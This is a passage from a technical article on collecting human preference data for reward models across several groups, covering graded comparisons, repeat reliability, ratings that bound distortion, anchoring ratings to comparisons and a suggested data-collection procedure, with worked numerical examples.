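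*Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids such guesses by learning the thresholds from the data. In its model, the chance of a label at or below grade $k$ is $\sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$, where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. If the thresholds between four grades are −2, 0 and 2, an answer that scores 1 point higher is rated "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 46% of the time, and worse the other 27%. On held-out comparisons, the predicted grade was within one step of the actual grade about 85% of the time.

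The model uses the same thresholds for everyone, though, so it will underestimate how much group 1 cares if group 1 reserves "much better" for enormous differences. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each group's scores would then be in units of its own typical error, which brings back the problem of adding Bradley–Terry scores across groups.

### Whether people repeat their grades

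Grades are useful only if they reflect something stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (58.6%) where they had first said "slightly better".

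This suggests that the grades carry information, but the sample is small. If both labels were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. A developer would need around 150 repeats of each label to detect such a difference consistently.

The researchers responded by dropping the slight preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a winner. This is reasonable if a slight preference is mostly noise, but it is risky with several groups, because a large majority with a mild but real preference would lose all its influence.

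Repeated comparisons can also replace guesses about what probability each label stands for. If we count any switch as a vote for the other answer, people in this study who said "much better" had a 74% chance of picking the same answer again, and those who said "slightly better" had a 59% chance. Both are much closer to an even split than the values Liu and colleagues assumed.

### How many ratings a ranking needs

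Suppose each person has ranked $m$ answers. With these rankings alone, the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least as fast as $m^2$. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) shows how a developer who can also ask for individual ratings can keep distortion below a fixed number, however large $m$ is, with a number of ratings per person that grows only with $\log^2 m$.

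The method works because a ranking makes each rating more informative. If someone rates the fifth answer in their ranking at 6, the four answers above it must be worth at least 6 to that person, and the ones below it at most 6.

1. Ask the person to rate their top answer. Call the rating $v$.
2. Set $k$ levels below it, at $v/m^{1/(k+1)}$, $v/m^{2/(k+1)}$ and so on down to $v/m^{k/(k+1)}$.
3. For each level, find the last answer in the person's ranking that reaches it. Start in the middle of the ranking, then move up or down by halves depending on the rating.
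4. Count each answer below the top one at the highest level it reaches, or as 0 if it reaches none.
5. Add up these values over everyone and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a person has ranked 16 answers and $k$ is 1. They rate their top answer 8, so the only level is 8/4 = 2. The developer then asks them to rate the 8th answer, which gets a 1, below the level. The 4th gets a 5, the 6th gets a 2.5 and the 7th gets a 1.5, so the 6th is the last answer to reach the level. The top answer counts as 8, the 2nd to the 6th count as 2 each, and the rest count as 0. The person gave five ratings in total.

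The values are crude, but the total error is limited. Rounding down to a level loses at most a factor of $m^{1/(k+1)}$. An answer that counts as 0 for someone is worth less than $v/m^{k/(k+1)}$ to them, and the method counts their favourite at its full value $v$. No answer has a higher counted total than the winner, so the value lost to these zeros is at most another $m^{1/(k+1)}$ times the winner's total utility. The best answer is therefore at most $2m^{1/(k+1)}$ times as good as the winner. Setting $k$ to $\log_2 m$ keeps this below 4.

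| Answers | Levels | Ratings per person, at most about | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 11 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 101 | 3.8 |

For 16 answers, the version with the constant guarantee can take more questions than rating every answer. It saves questions only on long lists, and a preference dataset usually has just a few answers per prompt.

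Simpler designs have weaker guarantees. If everyone rates only their top $\lambda$ answers, the factor is $1 + (m-1)/\lambda$. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) proves that with any fixed number $\lambda$ of ratings per person, the worst case grows at least as fast as $m^{1/\lambda}$. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that to keep the factor constant, the number of ratings must grow at least as fast as $\log m$. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, Amanatidis and colleagues conjectured that this many ratings would also be enough.

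The method adds up different people's ratings, so the ratings must share a unit and a true zero, though people's utilities don't need to have the same total. If ratings are wrong by a limited factor, such as half or double the true value, the method still works but with a weaker guarantee. That guarantee doesn't cover a shifted zero, because someone who avoids the ends of the scale and gives a worthless answer a 5 has overstated its value by an infinite factor.

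Amanatidis and colleagues also give a version without numerical ratings. People instead answer questions such as "is this answer at least twice as good as that one?", and the method again needs on the order of $\log^2 m$ of them. But to compare utilities between people, it has to assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi apply the result to training language models, with prompts in place of voters. They conclude that a small amount of cardinal data can provide information that comparisons miss, for example by flagging especially poor answers. The theorem assumes ratings from each voter, which here means ratings on every prompt. A developer could rate a random sample of prompts instead, but might miss the rare prompts with the most at stake. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi leave open how to calibrate such ratings to reflect true utility.

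### Seven ratings in the three-group example

When there are only a few answers, the developer can use the ranking to decide which rating to ask for. Suppose we have the three groups' rankings, and each group rates only its best and worst answers on a common scale from 0 to 10.

In case 2, group 1 gives A a 10 and C a 0. Group 2 gives B a 10 and A an 8, and group 3 gives C a 10 and A an 8. Every group has now rated A, so A's average is exactly 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 8.8. Group 1's utility for B could be anything from 0 to 10 and group 3's anything from 8 to 10, so B's average lies between 5.5 and 10. C's average lies between 5.3 and 6.0, always below A's, which rules C out.

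The developer can ask either group 1 or group 3 to rate B. Group 3's rating could shift B's average by at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, but group 1's could shift it by up to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the developer asks group 1. Group 1 gives B a 1, which narrows B's average to between 5.9 and 6.4, so A is the best answer. Asking group 1 to rate B also settles case 1.

| Ratings so far | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 1: C | Case 2: A | Case 2: B | Case 2: C |
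|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst from each group | 4.0 | 3.5 to 10 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 8.8 | 5.5 to 10 | 5.3 to 6.0 |
| Group 1 also rates B | 4.0 | **7.1 to 9.6** | 2.5 to 6.0 | **8.8** | 5.9 to 6.4 | 5.3 to 6.0 |

Seven ratings distinguish two cases that no number of rankings could. The ratings don't have to be precise. In case 2, group 1's average rating of B would have to be 7 instead of 1 for B to tie with A. If members' ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of ten members has a standard error of only 0.6.

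### Scores from comparisons, scale from ratings

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has ranked or rated, so it needs a way to learn from both kinds of data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary reference answer, so a high rating counts as a win against the reference. The model learns the reference's score along with the scores of the real answers.

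Researchers simulated ratings and comparisons of 100 items to see how a developer should divide a budget between the two. When they compared random pairs and all items mattered equally, a mixture did no better than either format alone. A mixture did better when the top items mattered most and the developer rated items first, then spent the comparisons on those that looked best. In one such test, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. The correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the top items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about equally well. But the budget was large enough to buy 1,000 ratings of every item, and the simulated raters all used the scale in the same way.

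Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined ratings and comparisons from real experts. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs, with ties allowed.

The experts agreed more when they compared than when they rated. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers split the experts into two halves, the correlation between the halves' rankings was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings. There were 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, which would favour comparisons, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers.

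They attribute the difference to experts using the scale differently. Likely causes are standards that drift from one painting to the next and the coarseness of the scale, since 50 paintings have to share five grades. Harshness alone can't be the reason, because Kendall's W depends only on each expert's ranking, and marking every painting a point lower doesn't change the ranking.

To fuse the formats, the researchers chose as anchors some paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, spread over different levels of the scale. They then estimated every painting's quality from the comparisons with Elo, the chess rating system, which moves the winner up and the loser down after each comparison. After each pass through the data, they pulled the anchors part of the way back towards their rated levels. Finally they converted each estimate $q$ to the 1–5 scale with

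$$1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b),$$

and chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors.

If a painting with $q = -1$ has a rating of 2 and one with $q = 1$ has a rating of 4, then $b$ is 0 and $a$ is about 1.1. A painting with $q = 0$ gets a 3 and one with $q = 2$ gets a 4.6, so the step from 0 to 1 adds a full point and the step from 1 to 2 adds only 0.6. The anchors fix two points on this curve, but the size of the steps elsewhere depends on its assumed shape.

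As a check, the researchers repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them, so the choice of method hardly matters once the anchors are in place. The distances between scores could still be wrong, because both methods used the same anchors and the same curve.

### What anchors identify

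Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use ratings to separate how good an answer is from how much people disagree about it. Their model gives each answer an average utility $r$ and a spread $s$, and assumes that individual utilities follow a normal distribution. The chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

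where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons leave the zero point open, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and also the unit, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ changes nothing.

Two yes-or-no questions about single answers can determine both. Suppose people say whether an answer clears a low bar $\tau_1$, such as "acceptable", and a high bar $\tau_2$, such as "excellent". If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ say yes, let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

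$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the bar for "acceptable" is at 0, the bar for "excellent" is at 1, and half of people call each of two answers excellent. If 84% call the first acceptable and 98% call the second acceptable, both have an average of 1, but the first has a spread of 1 and the second a spread of about 0.5. A direct comparison would split 50–50, which wouldn't reveal the value of that average or either spread.

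The formulas depend on the normal distribution, which doesn't fit a population of distinct groups. In case 2, 60% of people value B above 5 and 35% value it above 9.5. With bars at those two levels, the formulas put B's average at 6.8 instead of the true 6.15. The formulas also work only if the bars mean the same thing to everyone.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several judgements per pair. On MultiPref, a small model trained with anchor labels from an AI judge scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry training on the annotators' vote shares. On a second benchmark, PPE, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3%. Using half the anchor labels reduced RewardBench accuracy only slightly.

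All of the anchor labels came from AI judges or existing reward models, and the baselines didn't receive them. The gain may therefore come from a strong model's extra judgments about which answers are good rather than from a better-defined scale. Nobody has yet shown that a few human anchors would produce as large a gain.

### A procedure for several groups

A developer can start with a pilot in which members of every group both rate and compare the same answers. Half should rate first and half should compare first, so that neither format's results just repeat the other's. A few days later, they should judge some of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order. The reversal matters because the HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the second answers were better or just more recent in memory.

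The developer should use the repeats to measure how noisy each format is, separately for each group. Otherwise a group that is just less consistent, perhaps because it is working in a second language, could get too little weight when the scores are added. The developer should also measure how long each format takes each group, because noise and time together determine which format gives more information per hour.

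Most of the budget can then go to comparisons, with a separate reward model or set of scores for each group. A few ratings convert these scores to a common unit. Suppose two answers to a prompt differ by 2 points in both groups' scores, but group 1 rates them 9 and 3 while group 2 rates them 7 and 6. One point of score then equals 3 rating points for group 1 and half a rating point for group 2.

The developer should repeat this calculation on several kinds of prompt. If one point of score is worth 3 rating points on medical questions but 0.2 on spelling questions, the same conversion won't work for both, and each kind of prompt needs its own ratings. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must also set each group's zero point, for example by asking which answers are acceptable.

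The developer should collect further ratings where they could change the decision. For each answer a group hasn't rated, the developer can multiply the group's share of the population by the range of ratings that the group's ranking leaves open, as with group 1's view of B. The developer doesn't need to ask more about answers that can't win under any possible rating.

The developer should record who made each judgement, their group, the format and the order of the answers, and should keep the judgements that disagree with the rest. Discarding them raised agreement in Wang and colleagues' graded comparisons from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but it can also remove a small group's views from the data.

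Finally, the developer should check whether other plausible corrections for scale use would change the chosen answer. After the seven ratings in case 2, group 1's preference for A over B adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points to A's lead, and the other groups' preferences subtract at most 1.2, so A stays ahead as long as a point from group 1 is worth at least a third of a point from anyone else. Stretching every group's ratings to run from 0 to 1 reduces that worth to a fifth, and B wins. The choice between A and B then depends on whether groups 2 and 3 really are nearly indifferent or only rate as if they were. The developer can investigate this by having all three groups rate the same reference answers.
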